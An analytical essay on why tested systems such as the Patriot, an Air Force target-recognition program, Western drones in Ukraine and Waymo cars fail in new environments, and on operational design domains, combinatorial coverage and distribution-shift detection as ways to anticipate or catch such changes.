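In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot did well at intercepting ballistic missiles, which it had failed to do at Dhahran. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot batteries also fired on two coalition aircraft, which Fox News reported were an American and a British fighter, and three aircrew died. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy missile site.

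The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. A small error rate mattered much more because targets were rare, as with the drone detector's alarms. The board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very improbable mistake had many chances to occur.

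Such a mistake is also hard to find on a test range. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,000. If testers had flown 200 friendly sorties near the batteries at the same risk per sortie, they would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing a mistaken shot. A trial of that size with no mistaken shots would have provided very little evidence about safety in a crowded sky.

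Yet this environment, unlike the running time at Dhahran, was predictable, because the coalition planned its own flights and could have estimated before the war how heavily they would outnumber Iraqi missiles. It also had evidence that one of its main safeguards was weak. Mode IV, the electronic system that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves as friendly, had performed very poorly in many training exercises before it did so in Iraq. The board said it remained puzzled that there had never been enough support for a robust fix.

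The base rate alone does not explain the deaths. Batteries also had poor links to other air-defence systems and sometimes to their own battalion headquarters. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary says that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This change would probably reduce mistaken shots when most traffic is friendly, but checking each target takes time that crews may not have in the kind of attack the automatic procedure was meant for.

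### A learned model with a different sensor

The best-known military example from machine learning rests on a few remarks by one general. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 article on the news site Defense One, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, on an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well under ideal conditions. The program first received data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence in its answers was 90%.

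The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, which people often cite as the cause of the failure. Simpson described results for only two of the eight possible combinations of these conditions, so nobody can tell whether the angle alone would have caused the drop. He also gave no sample size and did not say what counted as a correct answer. If the program only had to decide whether an image contained a missile, 25% would be worse than guessing, but if it had to locate and identify every missile, the figure would mean something different.

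The program was also far more confident than it was accurate. A user who trusted its confidence would have expected about 10 mistakes in 100 answers, but there were about 75. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had supplied unsuitable training data. An analyst who reviewed only the answers that the program marked as doubtful would have missed many of the mistakes.

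This change of conditions was obvious beforehand. Simpson introduced the result with a sarcastic "What a surprise", and the Air Force found the problem in a test. Getting better data was harder than spotting the problem. According to the article, armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and they cannot photograph Russian or Chinese missiles whenever they need more examples.

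Military Times overstated Simpson's account in a 2026 article on Ukrainian drone makers, writing that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions". Simpson had described a test of an experimental program, not its use in combat. His remarks still show that a learned model can lose most of its accuracy without a matching drop in confidence, but they contain too little detail to support an estimate of how much accuracy other military models would lose.

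### Western drones under jamming in Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine need a radio link to their crew, and many also rely on satellite navigation. Russian forces jam both. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that small American drones had performed poorly in Ukraine, partly because jamming made them fly off course and get lost (Fornusek, 2024, *WSJ: Small US-made drones perform poorly in Ukraine*). Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, which had sent hundreds of drones, conceded that every class of American drone had a reputation in Ukraine for working less well than other systems. The newspaper also noted some successes, including in scouting and search and rescue.

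Ukrainska Pravda's *US worried its drones failed to turn tide in Ukraine* (2024) reports that Skydio went back to develop a new fleet. According to Army Technology, Skydio's later model, the X10D, began shipping that year with claimed resistance to electronic warfare.

Another American company, Anduril, sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones early in the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025) cites a person with direct knowledge of the matter, who said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite jamming could derail flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming from the start of the war, and that it had applied the lessons in an updated model delivered in December 2023.

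Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after they lost communication and missed targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril says its systems have hit many valuable targets. Britain's defence ministry, which arranged a later delivery of Altius drones to the Ukrainian Navy, told Reuters the navy was satisfied with them.

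Test results and front-line reports differ most for the HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing. Helsing (2026) said in a January statement that the drone had consistently achieved hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Bloomberg had just reported on a German defence ministry presentation. According to that presentation, as Kyiv Post recounts, only 25% of the drones had managed to launch in front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment. Three sources also told Bloomberg that Russian jamming repeatedly interrupted the drones' link to their operators, according to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg: Ukraine and Germany Suspend HX-2 Drone Orders*.

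The German newspaper WELT then described a Ukrainian document that recorded five hits in 14 attempts, according to Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. With so few attempts, the true hit rate could be anywhere between about 13% and 65%. Even 65% is far below the rate Helsing gave for its tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Either front-line conditions made the drone perform worse, or one of the two sets of flights was unrepresentative.

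Helsing rejected the claim of frequent launch failures, saying that the front-line tests had succeeded and that the unit involved had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones. The German ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Helsing also said it was too early to draw conclusions about performance at the front, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

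Very little of this shows a learned model failing in a new environment. The German presentation said that the drones Helsing supplied lacked the promised AI components for guidance and finding targets. If so, the early flights could not have tested those components. Most of the causes WELT listed, such as unstable video and awkward touch controls, did not involve Russian air defences. A failed launch might result from manufacture, transport or handling, and could perhaps have happened just as easily in Germany.

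A reporter for the German broadcaster DW later watched a Ukrainian crew use an HX-2 drone that could pick out targets for the pilot to confirm (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The motor failed to start at first because of a problem connecting to the ground station. The sky then clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew aborted the mission. On the next deployment, in better weather, the drone hit a truck.

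Incident labels can obscure whether an AI model or something else caused a failure. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) classes Anduril's crashes as failures of AI systems. Reuters reported two causes that retraining an image model would not have fixed: jamming and, for a crash during an American exercise in Germany, a faulty rotor.

Jamming was one of the most familiar features of the war by the time the HX-2 reached the front, though it may have surprised some makers in 2022. Helsing had said that it expected good results under electronic warfare. But a maker can know that an enemy will jam its drones without having tested them against the jamming in use that month. Helsing told DW that it was adapting the HX-2 to constantly changing Russian methods, and that too few of the drones had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

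### Systems that coped with the move

These cases became known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often tested systems cope with new conditions. Some drones have coped well. Brandon Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, said in Defense One's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024) that the company took its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to Ukraine in June 2024 and flew it within 1,000 metres of jammers with no effect on the aircraft. A Ukrainian military report also found that the V-BAT worked under jamming in ways that other drones could not. Sceptics in NATO and the United States still insisted on a trial against the enemy.

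In August a V-BAT flew about 100 kilometres beyond the front line and found Russian air-defence missiles, which Ukrainian rocket artillery then destroyed. Most of these details come from Tseng, whose company sells the drone, though a Ukrainian operator supported his account. Shield AI had tested the V-BAT in almost the same conditions it later faced, so in Parker's terms the June flights came close to a direct test. They do not show how a drone tested only in America would have performed.

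Experience from Ukraine has also proved useful elsewhere. InternetUA's *War experience in Ukraine helped German drone makers overtake the US* (2026, in Ukrainian) cites a WELT report that an upgraded HX-2 resisted heavy jamming during an American army exercise in Lithuania, where an American reconnaissance drone could not work effectively. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) reports that a British-Ukrainian drone came first in a field of more than two dozen invited companies at a Pentagon contest in the state of Georgia.

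*Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that Ukrainian demand for a version of the HX-2 was growing by October 2026. Two German attack drones passed live-fire trials the following month, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026). Passing brought them a step closer to first deliveries and troop training, but the HX-2 had also done well in trials before it had problems at the front.

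The successes are a selected group too. Designs that did badly in Ukraine are less likely to reach an exercise in Lithuania or a contest in Georgia, and companies have good reason to publicise the ones that do well. To estimate how often a move to new conditions goes wrong, researchers would need a list, drawn up before anyone knew the results, of systems that armed forces had moved. The public record falls far short of that. Anduril described its reported failures as isolated examples among hundreds of tests, but Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss how well the drones worked, citing state secrecy laws.

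## Can the approved environment be written down in advance?

Ariane 5's engineers reused a navigation unit whose specification left out the new rocket's flight path. One remedy is to list the conditions a system is approved for, so that anyone planning a new use can check it against the list. Engineers who build driverless cars already write such a list, which they call an operational design domain (ODD).

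### What an operational design domain contains

SAE J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions that developers designed a driving system to work in. At Level 3, the system drives under those conditions, but a person has to take over on request. At Level 4, it must drive under them without relying on a person to take over. ISO 34503, an international standard, gives manufacturers of Level 3 and 4 systems a common format for their ODDs. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Level 5 needs no ODD because a Level 5 car's domain is unlimited.

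An ODD consists of attributes and their permitted values. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, describes three groups of attributes: scenery (such as road type), environment (such as weather and light) and moving objects (such as pedestrians). *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) puts the idea in mathematical form. Slightly simplified, if each attribute Aᵢ is a set of possible values, then:

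OD = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ, and ODD ⊆ OD

The operational domain contains every combination of values that the attributes can describe, and the operational design domain (ODD) contains those the developers designed for. During a journey, the car's sensors estimate the current values, and monitoring software can check whether their combination is in the ODD.

If developers list permitted values one attribute at a time, they approve every combination of those values. An army that approves its drone for "desert or farmland" and "noon or dusk" has approved farmland at dusk, even if testers flew it over farmland only at noon.

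Developers also have to decide how to treat conditions missing from the list. ASAM OpenODD, a format for writing ODDs, has a restrictive mode that excludes anything unlisted and a permissive mode that allows it. The restrictive mode seems the natural choice for a weapon, but nobody can enforce it against conditions the system does not measure. For example, a drone that cannot recognise smoke will keep flying through it even when its ODD excludes smoke.

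A car that leaves its ODD should reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means a safe stop. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, writes in its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing with a California regulator, that its driving system can do this whenever a car meets conditions outside its limits. The system also alerts any trained driver on board, who may take over. A drone can't pull over to the roadside. Its crew might bring it home, or keep flying and ignore the detector, and either choice depends on the crew and the radio link. Researchers who adapted ODDs to autonomous ships defined an "operational envelope" that includes the abilities of human operators and the fallback arrangements, which is probably closer to what an army needs.

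Heyn et al. (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, write that the SAE definition of an operational design domain (ODD) leaves much open to interpretation, including how to argue that an ODD is complete. They also note that requirements are valid only in the context the engineers assumed, and that nobody can guarantee any level of safety outside the ODD.

### How Waymo gained cities and lost freeways

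The description of Waymo's approved ODD in California is short. It covers every type of road a taxi can reach within an approved map, at all speed limits and hours, and in "all rain, fog, and other conditions". It mainly excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the road.

In November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) expanded the map to include San Diego, Sacramento and other areas, and left the rest of the ODD unchanged. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, requires a company to update its passenger safety plan when it plans a change that would "materially affect" the approaches in the existing one. Waymo submitted its update in January 2026, and the commission approved the expansion in August (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

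These approvals allowed Waymo to carry passengers in San Diego, but they were not evidence that its cars would drive well there. Waymo's *Safe routine ready autonomous driving in new cities* (2025) describes how the company compares its performance in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, refines its driving model if necessary and validates the result. Snow needs more work because it is outside the ODD. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes tests in a snow chamber, simulated drives down snowy streets and real drives on icy roads, all before the company widens its service. Waymo therefore seems to assume that its existing evidence probably holds in a new city but needs checking, and that snow requires new evidence.

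Waymo's trouble in 2026 came in conditions that its ODD already allowed. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and then resumed the rides. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problems, a DMV spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

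The approved ODD had included freeways but did not list construction closures as an attribute, so a check against it would not have flagged them. Rain caused a similar problem that month, when several cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets and Waymo paused its service there (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The ODD included all rain but had no entry for standing water. Days later, Waymo paused service again, this time before a forecast storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Waymo can do this without amending its permit because the filing lets it tighten its day-to-day limits within the approved ODD.

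Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company emphasised that the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that average is correct, it may reveal little about construction zones, which probably account for a small share of Waymo's miles.

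### Counting the combinations in the data

A written list can approve conditions that the developers' data never included. Combinatorial coverage can find such gaps by counting combinations of conditions. Software testers use it for programs with too many settings to test in full. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that one or two settings cause most software failures. Testing every pair of setting values can therefore find many faults with few tests. Ten settings with ten values each have ten billion full combinations but 4,500 pairs, and each test covers 45 pairs.

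Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to compare machine-learning datasets. Developers first choose factors, such as terrain and season, and divide each into a few values. They then pick a number *t*, often two, and list every valid combination of values from *t* different factors. Combinatorial coverage is the share of those combinations that occur in a dataset *D*:

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

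Here |Dₜ| is the number of *t*-way combinations in the data and |Uₜ| is the number of valid ones. Set-difference coverage compares a target environment *T* with the source data *S*:

SDCCₜ(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

The numerator counts the combinations that occur in the target but not in the source. Despite the name, a high score means poor coverage. A score of 0 means the source contains every combination in the target, and a score of 1 means it contains none of them.

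Suppose the drone's contractor wants a detector for three terrains (desert, farmland and woodland), three seasons (summer, autumn and winter) and two viewing angles (overhead and oblique). There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 full combinations. The contractor has collected training images on three flights, one over desert in summer from overhead, one over woodland in autumn at an oblique angle, and one over farmland in winter from overhead. The commander wants to fly over farmland and woodland in autumn, at both angles.

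| | Possible | In training data | Needed for mission | Needed but missing | Set-difference coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 8 | 8 (100%) | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Pairs | 21 | 9 (43%) | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Full combinations | 18 | 3 (17%) | 4 | 3 | 75% |

If a checklist listed each value separately, the contractor would have covered everything on it. But the contractor has not covered 15 of the 18 full combinations, including three of the four that the commander needs. Nine well-chosen flights could cover all 21 pairs of values, but only half of the full combinations.

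Developers can also treat the correct answer as a factor. If none of the woodland images in the training data contains a tank, the detector has been trained on woods and on tanks, but never on the two together. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) mentions a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves that learned to detect snow instead, because its training data lacked huskies in snow.

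Experienced engineers leave such gaps too. Kuhn and colleagues describe tests that engineers at the train maker Bombardier Transportation wrote by hand. On average, the tests covered 78.6% of pairs of settings but only 13% of six-way combinations. It is less clear whether testing pairs is enough for a learned detector, because the finding about one or two settings comes from conventional software.

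### Moving an aircraft detector across California

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, tried set-difference coverage on aerial images. They had about 22,000 images from Southern California and 10,000 from Northern California, each labeled as showing a plane or not. They trained a neural network on the southern images and tested it on the northern ones. The goal was 98% accuracy, but the network reached 93%.

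To see whether they could have anticipated the problem from coverage, the researchers described each image by 12 factors: the average and variability of its red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They divided each factor into three ranges and paired each range with each of the two labels, which gave 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The southern images contained 60 of these and the northern images 67. Eight of the northern combinations (12%) were absent from the southern images, and all eight involved planes in dark images or in images with strongly varying colour or brightness. Only one southern combination (2%) was absent from the northern images.

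Lanus, Lee and Freeman report that a model moved from north to south had no such drop in performance. Coverage therefore correctly indicated whether performance would drop in each direction, but one pair of datasets is a very small sample. Also, nobody could have predicted from a score of 12% that accuracy would fall five points short.

The researchers then used the gaps to choose extra training data, this time looking at combinations of five factors.

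| Northern images added to training | Accuracy on northern test images |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| 146 that filled gaps involving the label | 96% |
| 157 that filled any gap | 97% |
| The same numbers, chosen at random | 95% |
| 80% of the northern set, about 8,000, to retrain one layer | 98% |

The advantage over random choice may be smaller than it looks. The researchers removed the added images from the test set, and the images that fill gaps ought to be the hard ones. A network with 95% accuracy gets about 500 of 10,000 images wrong. If all 146 gap images were among those 500, removing them would raise its score to 96.4% without any better training. That is the extreme case, but a fair comparison would test every version on the same images. An army can rely more on the finding that about 150 local images, even chosen at random, recovered two of the five missing points.

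### When coverage gives the wrong signal

In a later experiment, described in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues trained a classifier on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They used four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how much ink it had, and its region on a map produced by an autoencoder, a network that compresses images. The compressed version of each image determined its position on the map.

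The classifier did worse on images with unseen combinations of values. At a rotation of 45 degrees, it was right on 49% of images in which every pair of values had occurred in training, but on only 18% of images with at least one new pair. However, the scores for whole datasets were less reassuring.

| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Rotated pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Accuracy on images with no new pair |
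|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% |

As accuracy collapsed, the share of new pairs hardly changed, but the share of training pairs that no longer occurred rose in step. An army watching only for new combinations, as the California comparison would suggest, would have seen almost the same score at 15 degrees and at 90. At 90 degrees, more than two thirds of the images contained no new pair, and the classifier still got about four in five of those wrong. So although new combinations are a reason to test, finding none does not justify skipping the test.

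Cody and colleagues argue that the digit experiment is a counterexample to earlier critics' claim that coverage had no correlation with errors on natural images. However, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that the usefulness of coverage depends heavily on the dataset.

### Four definitions of "new", tried on the drone

A condition counts as new under the list definition if it falls outside the approved values, and under the coverage definition if it is missing from the data. Two other definitions start from the reasons for approving the system.

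A safety argument is the written reasoning that leads from test results to the conclusion that a system is acceptable. By one definition, an environment is new if it makes a stated assumption of that argument false. If the Patriot's engineers had made their assumption about running time a condition of approval, the first eight-hour run in the Gulf would have required a new assessment. The drone's safety argument might assume that an analyst checks every alarm before anyone fires. The US directive on autonomous weapons instead uses a fixed list of changes that require new testing.

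The other definition counts an environment as new if it raises risk above an accepted level. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company uses before deployment to achieve an "absence of unreasonable risk". For the drone, suppose the camera takes 10,000 images a week that contain no armoured vehicle, and the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of them. If the crew wrongly confirms one in 50 of those 100 alarms, it produces two mistaken targets a week. Perhaps one mistaken target in 100 has a person in or beside it in the desert, compared with one in two over farmland. Moving from desert to farmland would then increase mistakes that endanger someone from about one a year to one a week, even though the error rates stayed the same.

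The table applies all four definitions to changes the drone might meet. It assumes the army has approved the three terrains, three seasons and two angles in daylight, within a fixed map.

| Change | Outside the list? | New combination? | Broken assumption? | Unacceptable risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland in autumn | No | Yes | No | Unknown until tested |
| A similar desert beyond the map | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
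| Alarms go straight to gunners | No | No | Yes | Very likely |
| Inflatable tanks | No | No | Only if the argument mentions decoys | Likely |
| Overcast sky over the tested desert | No | No | No | High if the detector relies on shadows |

The last column matters most and is the closest to Parker's idea of adequacy for a purpose, but the army often cannot fill it in without a fresh assessment. The other three definitions take less work to check, and each can warn of changes that the others miss. A list can also raise needless alarms, as with the second desert. Assumptions are the best way to detect a change of mission, which does not show in the images. None of the three detects the overcast sky, so an army that uses all of them still needs to test occasionally in conditions that have raised no warning.

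### Unlisted factors and arbitrary cut-offs

Coverage can only reveal gaps in factors that somebody has listed. In the digit experiment, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared when the researchers left out the autoencoder's regions, because ink and loops hardly change when a digit is rotated. The remaining factors would have looked sensible to anyone who had not also tried the autoencoder's regions.

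Developers can at least test which recorded factors matter. Lanus, Lee and Freeman did this with RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft, by leaving particular conditions out of the training data and comparing the resulting performance. Biome (the type of natural landscape), hour of day and image resolution had statistically clear effects on a score combining missed aircraft and false alarms. Season had a borderline effect, and viewing angle had no clear effect. Such tests are a useful check on intuition, since an army might put viewing angle first because of the Air Force's missile example. But satellites look down from far above, so the result may not apply to a low-flying drone. Season may also matter more for other tasks. *Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping* (Hu, Robinson and Dilkina, 2020) found that models trained on some continents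 or seasons performed very unevenly on others.

Another answer is to let a model find the factors, as the autoencoder did. This can pick up differences nobody thought to record, but a commander would find it hard to act on an instruction such as "avoid region 14".

Cut-offs raise a different difficulty, because small choices can move an environment across the line. If the drone's contractor merges farmland and woodland into "vegetated ground", the share of missing pairs for the commander's mission falls from 50% to 20%, even with no new photographs. For the California images, Cody and colleagues also proposed measuring how far new images lie from the training images, with a cut-off based on the distances between random parts of the training set. On their scale, the distances averaged −11.8 within the southern data and −12.1 from south to north. Both sets varied by several times the gap between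 those averages, so they overlapped almost completely, although the network's accuracy was five points too low.

Any rule for approving or refusing a system needs a cut-off, so some arbitrariness in choosing it is hardly a reason to have no rule. Testers can make the choice less arbitrary by labelling some images at different distances and setting the cut-off where errors exceed what is acceptable for the mission. They can also limit the consequences of setting it in the wrong place. If crossing it means labelling 400 local images instead of repeating the whole trial, the army can set it low without creating too much work.

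### Small steps and an enemy who chooses the conditions

Several changes can each pass a test that their combined effect would fail. Suppose the army's rule is to reassess the drone whenever a move lowers the share of vehicles it finds by three points or more. The drone finds 95% over bare desert, then 93% over desert with scrub, 91% over scrub with scattered farms, 89% over open farmland, 87% among hedges and 85% in thin woodland. Each move lowers the share by only two points, but the drone now misses 15 vehicles in every 100 instead of 5. If the army measured the drop from the original desert instead of from the last approved place, it would have to reassess the drone at the second move.

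A fixed baseline therefore solves much of the problem, provided that nobody updates it. Waymo compares each new city with a "proven baseline", which works this way only if the baseline does not move with every successful launch. Cody and colleagues suggest revising their cut-off with data from successful missions, which uses real experience but could let the approved environment grow a little after every lucky flight. Conditions can also drift while the drone stays in one place, as crops grow and the enemy changes its habits. Statistical tests on incoming images can catch some of that drift. A fixed baseline will sometimes trigger an assessment because harmless changes have accumulated, which seems acceptable for a weapon but may be too much for a system that only sorts old footage.

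An enemy can defeat a sensible list by seeking out its gaps. Suppose vehicles under netting beside farmhouses at dusk appear in one of every 10,000 images. Testers who rank gaps by how often they occur would put this one near the bottom. If the enemy learned that the detector missed such vehicles, it could park most of its column beside farmhouses and move at dusk. Kuhn and colleagues point out that attackers of computer systems look for rare inputs in the same way. Lanus, Lee and Freeman add that an opponent might probe a model to estimate where it stops being reliable, or tamper with training data to create weak spots.

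Testers can use the same methods to search for gaps before the enemy does, and can rank those gaps by what an opponent could arrange rather than by what usually happens. They can also keep the list of approved conditions secret. Waymo can publish its ODD because the weather doesn't change in response, but an enemy could use an army's list to choose where to hide. The drone's crews still need the list to know when to distrust the detector, so they will have to carry copies to the front.

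## Can a change of environment be detected while the system is in use?

Monitoring software can detect many changes of environment, but only those that affect what it measures. When the drone moves from desert to woodland, its images look different, and a statistical test can detect the difference within a few hundred frames. If the enemy swaps half its tanks for good inflatable copies (a concept shift), the images may look the same. The army will then learn of the change only by checking whether some of the apparent tanks are real.

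| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare batches of new and old inputs | Stored inputs from the approved environment | Decoys that look real, and rare new objects |
| Compare the model's new and old outputs | Stored answers and confidence scores | Confident mistakes in the usual proportions |
| Flag single unfamiliar inputs | A measure of strangeness and a cut-off | New objects that resemble known ones |
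| Check answers against the truth | Known answers from the new environment | Recent or small falls in accuracy |

### Comparing new images with the approval trial

A two-sample test estimates whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same source. Images contain too many pixels to compare easily, so engineers first reduce each one to a few numbers. For the drone, one such number is the detector's confidence that the image contains an armoured vehicle. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two sets of scores:

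Z = max_s |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

Here F(s) is the share of images with a confidence of *s* or less. Suppose 80% of images from the desert trial scored 0.1 or less, compared with 70% of images from the woods, and the gap is no larger at any other score. Then Z is 0.10. With 1,000 images in each batch, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.06 in only 5% of comparisons, so the test uses 0.06 as its cut-off and raises an alarm. With only 100 new images, the cut-off rises to 0.14 and the test raises no alarm. With 10,000 images in each batch, the cut-off falls to 0.02, so the test will also flag differences too small to matter.

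In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several such methods on small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They added noise to the pictures, rotated them or removed examples of one class, then counted how often each method detected the change. The best method overall tested the classifier's confidence in each of its ten classes separately, with a stricter cut-off to allow for running ten tests.

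| New images | All shifts | Small shifts | Large shifts | Shifts affecting 10% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% | 66% |

The last column is the most worrying for the drone, since an enemy may change the appearance of only a few vehicles. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that very different inputs can be reduced to the same numbers, and they do not offer their method as a defence against deliberate attack. A monitor that checked only confidence scores might also have found nothing wrong in the US Air Force's missile test, where the program was 90% confident and 25% accurate.

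The tests also detected changes that did no harm. In one experiment, the old pictures showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier still worked well. They even detected a difference between the official training and test halves of the digit collection, because the sixes slanted slightly differently. To judge whether a change was harmful, the researchers trained a second classifier to tell old pictures from new, then checked the first classifier's answers on the pictures that looked most typical of the new batch. They still needed true answers for those pictures, but far fewer than for the whole batch.

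### Flagging a single unfamiliar image

Out-of-distribution detection scores how unfamiliar each input is. Engineers use it to assess whether a crew should trust the image currently on the screen, because a batch test cannot show this. Some methods base the score on the model's uncertainty, while others use the input's distance from the training examples, measured in the features the model has learned.

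Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures unfamiliarity. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance score ranked a random dog picture as stranger than a random picture from the familiar classes only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the network had not learned them. The drone's detector might likewise classify a combine harvester as a tank with high confidence if it learned to recognise tanks by their boxy hulls and tracks.

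Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether any algorithm could learn to recognise new classes of object from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if, as the familiar data grow, an algorithm's error approaches the best its family of rules can achieve, at a guaranteed rate and for every environment under consideration. This requires:

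min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

R_in is a rule's error on familiar inputs, R_out is its error on unfamiliar ones, and R_α is their weighted average, with weight α on R_out. The equation holds only if a single rule can do as well as possible on both kinds of input. Suppose tanks and a type of harvester missing from the training data sometimes produce the same blob in a thermal image. A rule must either accept the blob as familiar, which is wrong for the harvesters, or reject it, which is wrong for the tanks. The best compromise depends on how common the harvesters are, which can't be determined from the training data.

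Fang and colleagues also proved that, for some families of rules, the task can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. It is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), reaches the same conclusion for a second measure of success. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, but this gives an army no assurance about its own detector. A flag for unfamiliar images will probably catch a camera full of snow, but it is much less likely to prevent the potentially fatal mistake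 of taking a harvester for a tank.

### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

Suppose the correct answer for each possible image stays the same, and let *M* be the set of images that the detector gets wrong. The change in its error rate is then:

P*(M) − P(M)

where P is the old distribution of images and P* the new one. A monitor without true answers cannot observe *M*, so it has to rely on something that tends to change along with it.

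Several recent methods use disagreement between models. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe one called D3M. It generates many slightly different versions of a model's final layer and records the largest share of cases on which any version disagrees with the original. If that share is much higher on new data than on familiar data, D3M raises an alarm. The idea is that a model is often wrong on inputs where plausible versions of it disagree.

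Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested a related method, CALD, against 15 others on 14 shifts, seven of them harmful. The models they monitored were built for tables of data, though some tables held features extracted from images or text. Three of the older methods detected most of the harmful shifts almost every time, but they also raised alarms on most of the harmless ones. CALD did better. With the more suitable of two models, it detected at least 99% of batches in six of the harmful shifts and raised no alarm on at least 92% of batches in four of the harmless ones. But it raised an alarm almost every time on harmless changes in a bank's marketing data.

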